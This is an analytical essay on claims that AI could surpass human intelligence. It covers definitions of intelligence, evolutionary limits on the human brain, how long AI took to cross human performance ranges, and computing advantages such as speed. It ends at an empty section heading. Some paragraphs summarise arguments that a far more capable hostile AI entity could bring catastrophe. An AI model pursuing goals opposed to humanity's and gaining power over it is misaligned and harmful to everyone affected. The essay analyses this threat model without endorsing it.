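# How other minds might surpass the human mind, and how to judge claims of AI superiority before the systems exist

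## What is claimed when a future mind is said to be superior

A prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will think better than people do usually combines several claims: that a mind better than the human one could exist, that a particular way of building AI leads to it, and that the builders will succeed within a given time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) separated these claims in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, when introducing a list of advantages AIs might have over humans. He granted that predicting the strengths of machines nobody had built might look like "breathtaking audacity", "given past failures". Readers who felt that way, he suggested, could take the list as a comparison between humans and minds in general, and judge separately the audacity of claiming that a given approach to AI would achieve one of the advantages, or would do so "in less than fifty years".

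### The paper and its time

Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He announced the draft by e-mail on 21 April 2002. In his notice in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he presented it as the Singularity Institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence. Most of the paper is about how human intelligence works. Yudkowsky describes it as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, and he blames AI's earlier disappointments on the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. Only the last part covers what he calls seed AI, meaning AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. The passage about audacity is in that part.

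The chapter appeared more than four years later, in Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). By then Yudkowsky had reworded the opening. He still expected the programmers in the audience to find the predictions audacious, but thought evolutionary psychologists would be "less awed", since they knew the human mind to be in many ways "an astonishingly flimsy piece of work". He did not change the invitation to judge the approach separately from the date.

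Researchers of the period had reasons to avoid the subject. Each setback in the chronology in *AI winter* followed large promises. Britain cut funding in 1973 after the critical Lighthill report, and the American defence research agency DARPA made cutbacks in 1973–74. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and in the 1990s Japan's fifth-generation computer project quietly dropped its original goals. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their introduction that work on general intelligence had got "a bit of a bad reputation" and was seen as similar to building a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair because no known law rules out a thinking machine, whereas physical law rules out perpetual motion.

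In another chapter, Peter Voss, who was running his own general-intelligence project, offered a caricature of the field. Of all the people working in AI, he said, 80% do not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% do not believe that human-level AI is possible, "either ever, or for a long, long time". Of those who remain, 80% work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the people left after that have a poor conceptual framework. These figures, which should not be taken literally, would leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016 of the field, or fewer than two researchers in a thousand. His second step groups people who think a machine mind is impossible with people who think it is merely distant. The book's preface treats them separately. Among scientists who accepted the possibility, Goertzel and Pennachin had heard serious estimates as short as five to ten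 years and as long as centuries. So people who agreed that a machine mind could exist still differed about when it would arrive by a factor of twenty or more.

### Mind, intelligence and advantage

A mind in general is any system that thinks and acts across many domains, whatever it is made of. Yudkowsky admitted that no theory of such minds existed and that none could be drawn from humans alone, but he held that one can know humans are "a noncentral special case" before having the theory. He also warned against using this broad term to lower the standard for calling a system intelligent, even though researchers may relax the constraints on how it achieves intelligence.

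Calling a machine's intelligence superior requires a standard that human tests do not supply. An IQ score places a person within a population. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) point out that this breaks down for machines, since some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population changes with every advance in technology. The content of human tests is also unsuitable, because memory and arithmetic tasks once considered hallmarks of human intelligence are trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute measure that presupposes no particular senses, goals or hardware. They drew on a survey of expert definitions to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and acts on them.

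Their formal version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale that stops at 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments weigh heavily and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. No algorithm can compute K in general. The formula is a definition, and anyone who wants an actual test has to approximate it.

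The weights are open to dispute. Legg and Hutter defend them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the mathematics. The choice of weights can determine which mind ranks higher. Suppose, with invented scores, that mind A earns 0.9 in a simple environment and 0.3 in a complex one, while mind B earns 0.5 and 0.8. If the simple environment carries two thirds of the weight, A wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If the complex one does, B wins by 0.7 to 0.5. Only a mind that does at least as well in every environment, and better in at least one, is superior under every weighting. In all other cases, "more intelligent overall" depends partly on which environments the speaker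 cares about.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that the AI researcher Pei Wang instead defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. If a machine wins by using enormous computing power, Legg and Hutter's score counts the win and deducts nothing for the power used, whereas on Wang's view a system that never runs short is not showing intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter's wider definition is more useful for asking whether some mind could surpass humans, since people who hope for or fear such a mind care mostly about what it could get done. Their definition also doesn't specify a mechanism, so one can agree with Yudkowsky that intelligence needs a great many specialised parts and still measure the outcome as Legg and Hutter do.

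An advantage is a property that lets one mind reach its goals better than another, other things equal. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) uses the word a little more broadly, for any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more "optimization power" than humans. Optimization power is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as mental faculties. By this definition, a rich machine has an advantage over a poor one even if the two think equally well.

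The clause "other things equal" matters because other things seldom are equal. Yudkowsky's section opens with the advantages on the human side, including around 10^14 synapses working in parallel and a long record as "proven software". He added that the strengths of ordinary computer programs, such as their immunity to boredom, would not necessarily carry over to a real AI, any more than an amoeba's traits carry over to a human. Someone who lists a mind's advantages must still weigh them against its disadvantages to judge whether it is superior overall.

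### Better at one task, at most tasks, or decisively

Machines surpassed humans at single tasks long ago. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, solved problems in a way that does not generalise outside its domain. He borrows Voss's picture of an "ability surface", a landscape in which each point is a domain and the height is the mind's skill there. Deep Blue's surface is one tall spike on a plain. When two minds have surfaces of very different shapes, whether one is better at most tasks depends on how tasks are counted, which is the weighting problem again. Yudkowsky adds that some spikes matter more than others, because high ability in learning or self-improvement tends to lift the rest of the surface.

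The mathematician I. J. Good set a much more demanding standard in the mid-1960s. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

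In a post on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, the philosopher John Danaher identified a missing premise in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He called it the decisive advantage thesis, which says that future AIs will have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans. For Good's explosion to happen, machines must be better than people at every cognitive ability needed to build intelligent machines. Danaher found the same thesis in an argument that an entity vastly more powerful than humanity, with goals opposed to humanity's, would probably bring doom. That argument needs the thesis because a hostile machine no more capable than a human would be about as worrying as a hostile human.

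Danaher then went through Sotala's list and judged it a "reasonably powerful case" that was still not enough, because someone must also show that the advantages are of the right kind. That is correct, but his two arguments require different kinds of advantage, so calling an advantage "decisive" is incomplete without saying what it decides. A machine could be decisively better at designing AI and mediocre at persuading people or running a supply chain, and Good's feedback loop might still work. The argument for catastrophe requires power over the world, which is Sotala's optimization power, including money and allies.

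A claim of superiority also needs a comparison group. Good compared his machine with any single person, but Sotala worries about digital minds that together hold more optimization power than humanity does. The second standard is far harder to meet. People accomplish much of what they do through organisations, so a machine could outthink every individual alive and still fall short of what a large institution can do.

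If a comparison can count groups of humans, it can also count groups of AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler argued that performance beyond the human level might come from a growing stock of AI services rather than a single mind. These services would include translation, design, planning, testing and the development of new services. General intelligence, on his account, is the ability to develop new capabilities, and the stock as a whole would have it even though no single system in it did. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, puts it this way: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his term "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial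 general intelligence". Such a stock can produce agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, but agents do not drive it.

Drexler also distinguished between learning quickly, which leads people to call a child intelligent, and performing well, which leads them to call an expert intelligent. An expert who could no longer form new long-term memories after an injury could still solve hard problems and would still seem intelligent. The two abilities usually occur together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing further. A claim of superiority may therefore concern what a system can do today or how quickly it can learn to do something new, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

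The services view still allows for superhuman performance and a feedback loop, since Drexler expected automated AI research to speed up AI research. But it rejects the inference from superhuman performance to a superhuman agent with its own aims. This matters because the argument for catastrophe, as Danaher states it, begins with "an entity". Drexler still saw danger, granting that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and that a rich stock of services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Yudkowsky suspected that the hard line between a group and an individual might be a peculiarity of human minds. If so, whether a closely linked pool of services counts as one mind depends partly on how we define the term, but the definition doesn't settle whether the pool as a whole pursues a goal.

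### The three claims and the chain that joins them

With the terms defined, the 2002 passage yields three claims. The possibility claim is that some mind could surpass humans in a stated respect. The approach claim is that a particular way of building AI can produce such a mind. The timing claim is that this approach will succeed by a stated date.

The timing claim implies the approach claim, which implies the possibility claim, because whatever a method can produce can exist. The reverse implications do not hold. A superior mind might be possible even if a favoured method never yields one, and a sound method might take two centuries. The failure of an approach therefore refutes the approach claim but not the possibility claim. The implications hold only if the "stated respect" is the same in each claim. A program that beats every human at chess proves that superhuman chess is possible, but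 it proves nothing about superhuman minds in general.

A mind may be possible, in that physics allows it, yet beyond anything human designers could work out. Yudkowsky wrote that perhaps there is a barrier such that 750 megabytes of DNA can specify a system with general intelligence but no amount of human design can. He thought this unlikely, but stated that his whole discussion of self-improving AI assumed that people can solve the problem of building a general intelligence. If such a barrier exists, every approach claim about human-built AI fails, but the possibility claim about minds is unaffected.

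Probabilities show how far apart the claims can lie. The chance that a given approach delivers a superior mind by a given date is a product:

P(possible) × P(approach works, if possible) × P(by the date, if it works).

For example, someone might be 95% confident that a superior mind is possible, give a certain approach a 40% chance of working if it is, and give that approach a 30% chance of producing one by a given date if it works. The overall chance of success by that date is then 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.114, or about 11%. This person can consistently say that superior minds are almost certainly possible and that this approach very likely won't produce one by then.

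A speaker can argue for the first factor and then assume the product. The speaker gives good reasons for thinking the human mind can be improved, the audience grants the 0.95, and the speaker goes on to describe what the machines will do when they come, as if the audience had granted that as well. Yudkowsky's separation guards against this, though he does not always keep to it in his own list. He counts the ability to absorb new hardware under minds in general, and supports it with the rate at which chips were improving and the new funding a successful AI project might attract. Those points about computers and research budgets bear on an approach and a date, so a reader who had agreed to consider only minds in general has not agreed to them.

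Critics can make the opposite mistake, inferring from a missed date that an approach has failed, and from a failed approach that such a mind is impossible. We can use Bayes' rule with the invented figures to check how much each disappointment should count. If the approach definitely fails, two cases remain: such a mind is possible but this approach was the wrong one (0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57), or it was never possible (0.05). The probability that it is possible is then 0.57 / 0.62, or about 0.92, down from 0.95.

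| What has happened | Such a mind is possible | This approach can produce one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| The date passes without success | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| The approach proves unable to work | 0.92 | 0 |

So a missed date should somewhat lower our confidence in the approach, but hardly change our confidence that a superior mind is possible. A long run of failures adds up, though. Suppose ten different approaches fail, each of which had a 40% chance of working if such a mind was possible, independently of the others. The probability that such a mind is possible then drops from 0.95 to about 0.10. If each had only a 5% chance, ten failures lower it to 0.92, the same as a single failure of an approach with a 40% chance. How much AI's past failures count against the possibility of machine minds therefore depends on how good the attempts were. Yudkowsky thought them poor, since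 most had tried to get all of intelligence out of a single idea. Goertzel and Pennachin made much the same criticism of the Japanese fifth-generation project. They believed the field had responded by giving up on building integrated minds, when it should have given up on building them without a theory. A critic who regards those efforts as serious attempts by able people has better grounds for doubt, and the two sides can argue about the quality of the attempts without first agreeing on whether a superior mind is possible.

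The product also applies to only one approach. If three independent approaches each had the same 40% and 30%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds by the date would be 0.95 × (1 − 0.88³), or about 0.30, nearly three times the figure for one alone. Real approaches borrow from one another and may share a flaw, which lowers the chance towards 0.11. Goertzel and Pennachin's book presented several designs that contradicted one another, so many of the contributors had to be wrong on important points, and the editors allowed that success might yet come from methods "totally unrelated" to any of them.

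## Why the human mind is unlikely to be the best possible

We can argue that other minds could surpass the human mind without mentioning computers. The argument can start with whether the process that produced the human mind had the means and the time to find the best design available.

### Evolution as a designer

Yudkowsky describes evolution as trial and error without intelligent guidance. Mutations alter the genome at its lowest level, recombination shuffles genes at random, and the only test is whether the whole organism leaves descendants in the conditions it meets. The results are impressive because the process has run for so long. But evolution has great difficulty making two changes that help only together, because neither spreads while the other is rare.

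Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If 20% of the population carries each gene, the chance of being born with all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A gene for the lens would do its carriers almost no good, since only 1 in 625 of them would have the other four parts. Complex organs have to evolve more slowly, with each new part being useful given what the whole species already has. Evolution is very unlikely to find a design that can't be built up this way, however good the design is.

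His other example is the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. The 64 codons stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are synonyms. Reassigning one of these synonyms to a new amino acid would widen the range of proteins an organism could build. But the codon already occurs throughout the genome, so reassigning it would alter every protein whose gene contains it, unless millions of other mutations replaced it with a synonym at the same time. A human engineer could plan ahead, making the replacements first and then reassigning the codon, but evolution cannot, because the replacements bring no benefit until the codon is reassigned.

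The example is slightly oversimplified. Synonymous codons are useful because a mutation that turns one into another does no harm. Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, have a slightly different code, so such changes are not impossible. But mitochondria have tiny genomes, and a change in their code would disrupt far fewer proteins, so if Yudkowsky's argument is right, we would expect an exception there.

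Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change is harmful although some large change would help. The human appendix is an example. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) argue in *The Wisdom of Nature* that our ancestors would probably have been better off without one, because it easily becomes infected. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so natural selection does not gradually eliminate it.

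Evolution has also had little time to work on deliberate reasoning. Yudkowsky dates fully modern humans to the last 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is 2,000 to 4,000 generations of 25 years. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 10% takes 92 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, while one that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so a mutation that appeared 4,000 generations ago would have needed an advantage of about 0.23% to reach half the population by now. Selection on most traits is weak, and a complex new mental faculty would need many helpful mutations, largely one after another.

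Some traits can evolve quickly. The ability of adults to digest milk spread within the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, after people began to keep dairy animals. But that change only lets adults keep producing an enzyme that infants already make. Yudkowsky similarly argues that evolution has had enough time since modern humans appeared to adjust the amounts of existing things, but not to build new machinery. Perception, memory and attention took shape before there was any deliberate reasoning for them to serve, and evolution has not rebuilt them since.

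Yudkowsky still expects the brain to contain an "intimidatingly huge number of simple functional optimizations", and he warns designers against discarding features that look pointless. The brain region for recognising faces, for instance, may also let people acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds. If the argument is right, the brain has excellent parts in an overall arrangement that nobody planned. We should therefore be more suspicious of claims to improve on human vision, which is ancient, than of claims to improve on human algebra.

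### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg took seriously the suspicion that nature knows best when they wrote about drugs, genetic changes and other ways of improving people. Doctors often fail even to repair the body, so a plan to improve a healthy one deserves some doubt. Bostrom and Sandberg put this doubt as a question, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the proposed change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved to be that way?

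"The Wisdom of Nature", by Bostrom and Sandberg, gives three kinds of reason why evolution might not already have made a possible improvement to humans. The first is changed tradeoffs. Evolution struck its compromises for hunter-gatherers on the African savannah, and different ones may suit modern conditions better. The second is value discordance. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people also want other things. Contraception, for example, is an improvement by human standards that evolution would never have favoured. The third is evolutionary restrictions. Some traits would have helped our ancestors, but evolution could not produce them, could not reach them from where it was, or had not yet had time to spread them. For example, no animal has a titanium skeleton, because cells cannot join microscopic metal crystals into continuous metal.

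A good answer removes one reason to expect the change to fail, though there may be others. If no one can find a good answer, the change probably has an unnoticed drawback.

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For most of human history, food was often scarce and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limited how large the brain could grow. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so these limits constrain them less. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore give a "green light" to the idea of moderately increasing brain growth before birth, prolonging it in infancy, or raising the energy available for thinking.

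The gain in cognitive ability from a larger brain might be modest. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) revises an earlier estimate of the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability from about 0.33 to about 0.4. Squaring these figures shows that brain size is associated with only 11% to 16% of the variation in ability between people, and some of that association may not be causal. But even a modest gain is enough to support the claim that better minds are possible, because the energy a brain needs and the width of the birth canal partly limit human brain size, and a mind free of those limits could have more resources for thinking.

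It is unclear whether needing less sleep would be an improvement. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, both let people stay awake longer. If sleep only saved energy, this would be another tradeoff that has changed since humans evolved, and well-fed people could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions, which researchers understand poorly, so nobody can yet say whether its benefits still justify the hours it takes.

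The challenge was made for modifying humans, and its answers change for a mind built from scratch. Many of the old compromises disappear, since a machine has no birth canal and does not forage. Limits on what evolution could build also explain much more often why humans lack a useful feature. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced high-performance silicon chips to assist the brain, even if the chips would have been very useful. But they add that this explanation works only if evolution was also unable to produce the same effect by other means, a condition that people who list the advantages of machines tend to forget. If evolution could have produced the effect with neurons, the absence of silicon does not explain why it didn't.

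A computer doesn't get tired, but sleep may do something that any mind with a memory needs, such as sorting what it learned during the day. If so, a builder would have to supply that function in another way, which might take extra time or hardware.

Someone who builds a machine also has to get the whole thing working first, whereas someone who modifies a human begins with a working mind. Bostrom and Sandberg compare enhancement to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, which takes far less skill than designing a car. So for machines, the challenge is easier to answer as a question about what could exist, but less informative about whether anyone can make it. The 2021 version of the chapter adds in a footnote that engineers with much better technology than ours could more plausibly hope to outdo evolution, which is a sensible judgement about engineers rather than about evolution.

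### Would machines stop at the human level?

Even if better minds than ours are possible, machines might reach the human level and stay there. People who think this unlikely often say that it would be too much of a coincidence. The human level was shaped by one primate's diet, its pelvis and the few thousand generations it has had for reasoning. Machines have a different history and different constraints, so there is no obvious reason for their progress to end at the same level.

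The argument has a hidden condition, which is that the method of building the machines has no connection of its own to the human level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of Good's intelligence explosion, makes the condition explicit. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His argument for getting from the first to the second goes as follows:

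1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method, meaning a method that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

So if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort prevents it. The second and third steps follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on whether the first is true.

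Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be improved to produce anything greater. Chalmers gives two examples. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but nobody can get geniuses by doing it better. Brain emulation means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Better emulations would come closer to human intelligence, but a perfect one would only match the person whose brain it copies. Progress by this method, or by any other that works purely by copying people, would stop at the human level for that reason, not by coincidence. Whether training on human-written text is such a method is a question about only one approach.

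Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible. He also expects that emulation would soon lead to an extendible method, because researchers could run the emulated brains faster, modify them and learn from them how thinking works. This seems right, but he defines an extendible method as one that can easily be improved, and researchers may find a method easy to improve for years and then get less and less for their effort. The coincidence argument gives a reason to doubt that the slowdown will come precisely at the human level, but no reason to think that machines will get far beyond it.

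There are three ways to resist the claim that people could build minds better than their own. First, humans might already be as intelligent as anything can be. This seems unlikely for a brain whose evolution was constrained by food shortages and narrow hips, although there are independent arguments for a low upper limit on intelligence. Second, the human mind might be a local optimum, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Evolution does get stuck at local optima, but a builder who starts from a different design need not. Third, people may lack the ability to create anything more intelligent than themselves.

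Chalmers finds none of the three very plausible in advance. The third deserves more attention than he gives it, because it would not require a coincidence either. If designers of any species have difficulty as their creations approach their own level, then human designers will have difficulty at the human level. But people have already built machines that do particular things far better than their builders can. Deep Blue's programmers, who could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, gave the machine a procedure for finding good moves and did not need to know the moves. It is less certain whether this carries over from chess to thinking in general.

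### How long machines take to cross the human range

If the human level has no special significance, machines should pass through it without slowing down. How long that takes depends on the width of the human range, the span from an untrained person to the best expert. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), the researcher Katja Grace described the usual argument that this range is narrow. According to this argument, the slowest and cleverest humans have almost identical brains, so they must lie very close together in the space of all possible intelligence, and AI will cross the gap "in a blink". Grace called the argument "superficially plausible".

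AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace was writing, later measured how long AI took to cross the human performance range in some tasks. The best documented case is in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how many points each will score against the other. A beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. Programs took 49 years to cross that range, from 1957, when one reached roughly 800, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 match victory as the end point because it did not count one match as proof of greater strength.

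By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in the fourteen years after they left it. The first rating comes from a chart without a source, and ratings from computer tournaments may not match human ones exactly. Even so, there is no sign that programs slowed down on reaching the level of the best human, and the coincidence argument would lead us to expect no slowdown there. However, chess programs did not have a short stay in the human range.

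AI took more than thirty years to cross the range of human performance in two other board games, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, AI Impacts put the time from beginner to high professional level at about twenty years. ImageNet, a test of naming what a photograph shows, is the exception to these long crossings, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

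| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Naming images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, asks how such numbers can be reconciled with the common-sense case that AI would cross the human range quickly. One answer, from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, is that similar brains need not perform similarly. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually, so people will differ in ability even if the design is hard to improve. Breaking a random part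 usually makes a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part will make it better. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that an AI performing at the level of the first is close to the level of the second.

The image test suggests that the width of the human range also depends on the task. Machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person at naming images, but only three more to match a trained one. In chess, the first complete program already played like a beginner, and machines took another half century to cover the rest of the human range. This difference fits how long evolution had to refine each ability. Vision is ancient and highly refined in nearly everyone, so even untrained people name images well, and training adds comparatively little. Chess draws on deliberate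 reasoning, where beginners are bad and practice makes an enormous difference. One image test is weak evidence, however, and AI Impacts points out that most of its cases are board games.

Machines have recently reached expert level much faster than they used to. In their review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found that machines have repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39%. Models passed the specialists within about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points out of 42, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the computers had run for days. A year later, the company's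 Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points, working from the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

These figures don't measure the same distance as the older ones. AI Impacts measured from beginner level, while researchers usually create a new test when models can already do some of it, so the newer figures leave out the earliest progress. The time taken also depends on how much money and computing power people put in, and far more has gone into recent models than ever went into draughts. Still, the change is large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge models for years now last only months. Models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test designed to favour human experts.

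When AI overtakes people at a task depends on how reliable it has to be. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding by the testing organisation METR that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a system would need a little over three years to go from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take a forty-hour week. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks it can handle are about a quarter as long, so it would reach any given length two doublings, or about fourteen months, later. For work that must almost never go wrong, the delay is longer and much harder to estimate.

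### An uneven profile of abilities

It would be a coincidence if machines stopped at the human level, and a greater one if they reached it in everything at the same time. Brains and computers have different strengths, so we should expect a machine to be far ahead of people at some things while still behind at others, and there may never be one that is simply "as intelligent as a human".

In their review, Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison of AI agents and human experts on AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. Margondai and colleagues also report that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

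AI performance on office work is uneven too. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval, discussed by Margondai and colleagues, for which experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results without knowing which came from a machine. They judged the best model of 2025 to be at least as good as the human expert in just under half of the tasks. That was roughly three times the rate for the previous year's models, though the graders did not agree very closely.

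Agents did worse when the work was more like a whole job. TheAgentCompany, introduced in 2024, simulates a software firm in which agents have to browse, write code and deal with simulated colleagues. The best agent completed about 30% of the 175 tasks on its own. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of running a simple business over a long period, every model had some runs that went wrong and never recovered.

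A machine can be good at single tasks and still bad at a long job, because mistakes add up. For example, if it gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its errors, it will get through twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Such gaps can shrink quickly, though. When researchers released GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people and hard for machines, in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15%. AI agents have scored much higher since.

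How easy the work is to check also matters. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model on its successes and failures. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, such as deciding which finding in a study is most important.

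## Advantages that come from running on computers

Machines have uneven abilities partly because of their hardware, which is also the source of some of their proposed advantages. Anyone with a working software mind can run it on a faster computer, give it more memory or copy it, all without knowing how it thinks. Editing the mind itself is harder because it requires understanding how the mind works.

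### Speed

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces ten advantages that Bostrom listed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, beginning with speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. The processor's serial speed, the number of steps it can perform one after another in a given time, is therefore about ten million times higher. At the neurons' rate, a brain that recognises a face in half a second can use no more than a hundred steps in a row, and it succeeds because billions of neurons work at the same time.

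A processor that takes ten million times as many steps a second as a neuron would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky suggested counting each signal at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as roughly one arithmetic operation. If all 10^14 synapses signalled at the peak rate, the brain would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second. A single processor that performs one operation per cycle, or 2 × 10^9 a second, would need ten million seconds, nearly four months, to do what the brain does in one second. On these figures, it would think far more slowly than a person.

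Both sides of the comparison are crude, since most neurons fire far below their peak rate and a mind not copied from the brain might need much less computation. But the machine clearly has to use much of its speed to make up for the brain's parallelism, or else use many processors at once. Yudkowsky noted that a computer can use serial speed to do parallel work, but slow neurons cannot combine into a fast one. He therefore expected the largest gains in simple, routine reasoning, which needs little parallel work.

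Using many processors has a limit of its own, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors and the rest cannot, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

The denominator is the new running time as a share of the old one. With f = 0.9 and n = 1,000, it is 0.1 + 0.0009, so a thousand processors finish the job only about 9.9 times faster than one would. Adding more hardly helps, because the tenth of the job that cannot be divided still takes as long as before.

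| Share of the job that can be divided | Speed-up with 1,000 processors | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |

The same formula applies to a fast mind that has to wait for slow physical processes. Suppose a chemist spends 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for reactions to finish. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster but has to wait for the same reactions would finish the project 9.9 times as fast.

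Han (2026), in the Chinese-language report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system for large mathematical projects built by a team mostly from Tsinghua University. It uses AI to formalise proofs, which means rewriting them as code so that a computer can check every step. FormaTheoria works on independent tasks in parallel but makes changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project. It ran 4.2 times faster than without parallel work. If Amdahl's law were the only limit on this speedup, at most 24% of the work would have been impossible to divide.

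One of its proofs contained 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depended on the previous one was 458 layers deep. That is an average of about 66 statements per layer. If every statement took equally long to prove, even an unlimited number of workers could have finished at most about 66 times faster than one.

Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl's law. In practice, people with more processors take on larger problems, and the growth is usually in the divisible part. If a ten-hour job includes one hour of indivisible work, a thousand processors could finish it in just over an hour, or they could work the full ten hours and do a thousand times as much of the divisible work. A mind with more parallel hardware might therefore consider far more possibilities before it decides, without thinking any faster.

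Sotala points out that even a mind running only 10% faster would gain more than a month each year. He also describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner. If the first design takes two years and each generation doubles the researchers' speed, the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, which total less than four years however many generations follow. But if each generation also takes a year to manufacture, ten generations take about fourteen years, and after the first few generations nearly all the time goes to manufacturing.

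Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, thought it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, "given a sufficient supply of hardware". They also expected each further increase in speed to cost more as computers approach the limits of technology. The claim is reasonable as a description of what could exist, but because it assumes enough hardware, it is a poor guide to how fast the first such minds would be.

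### Size, memory and energy

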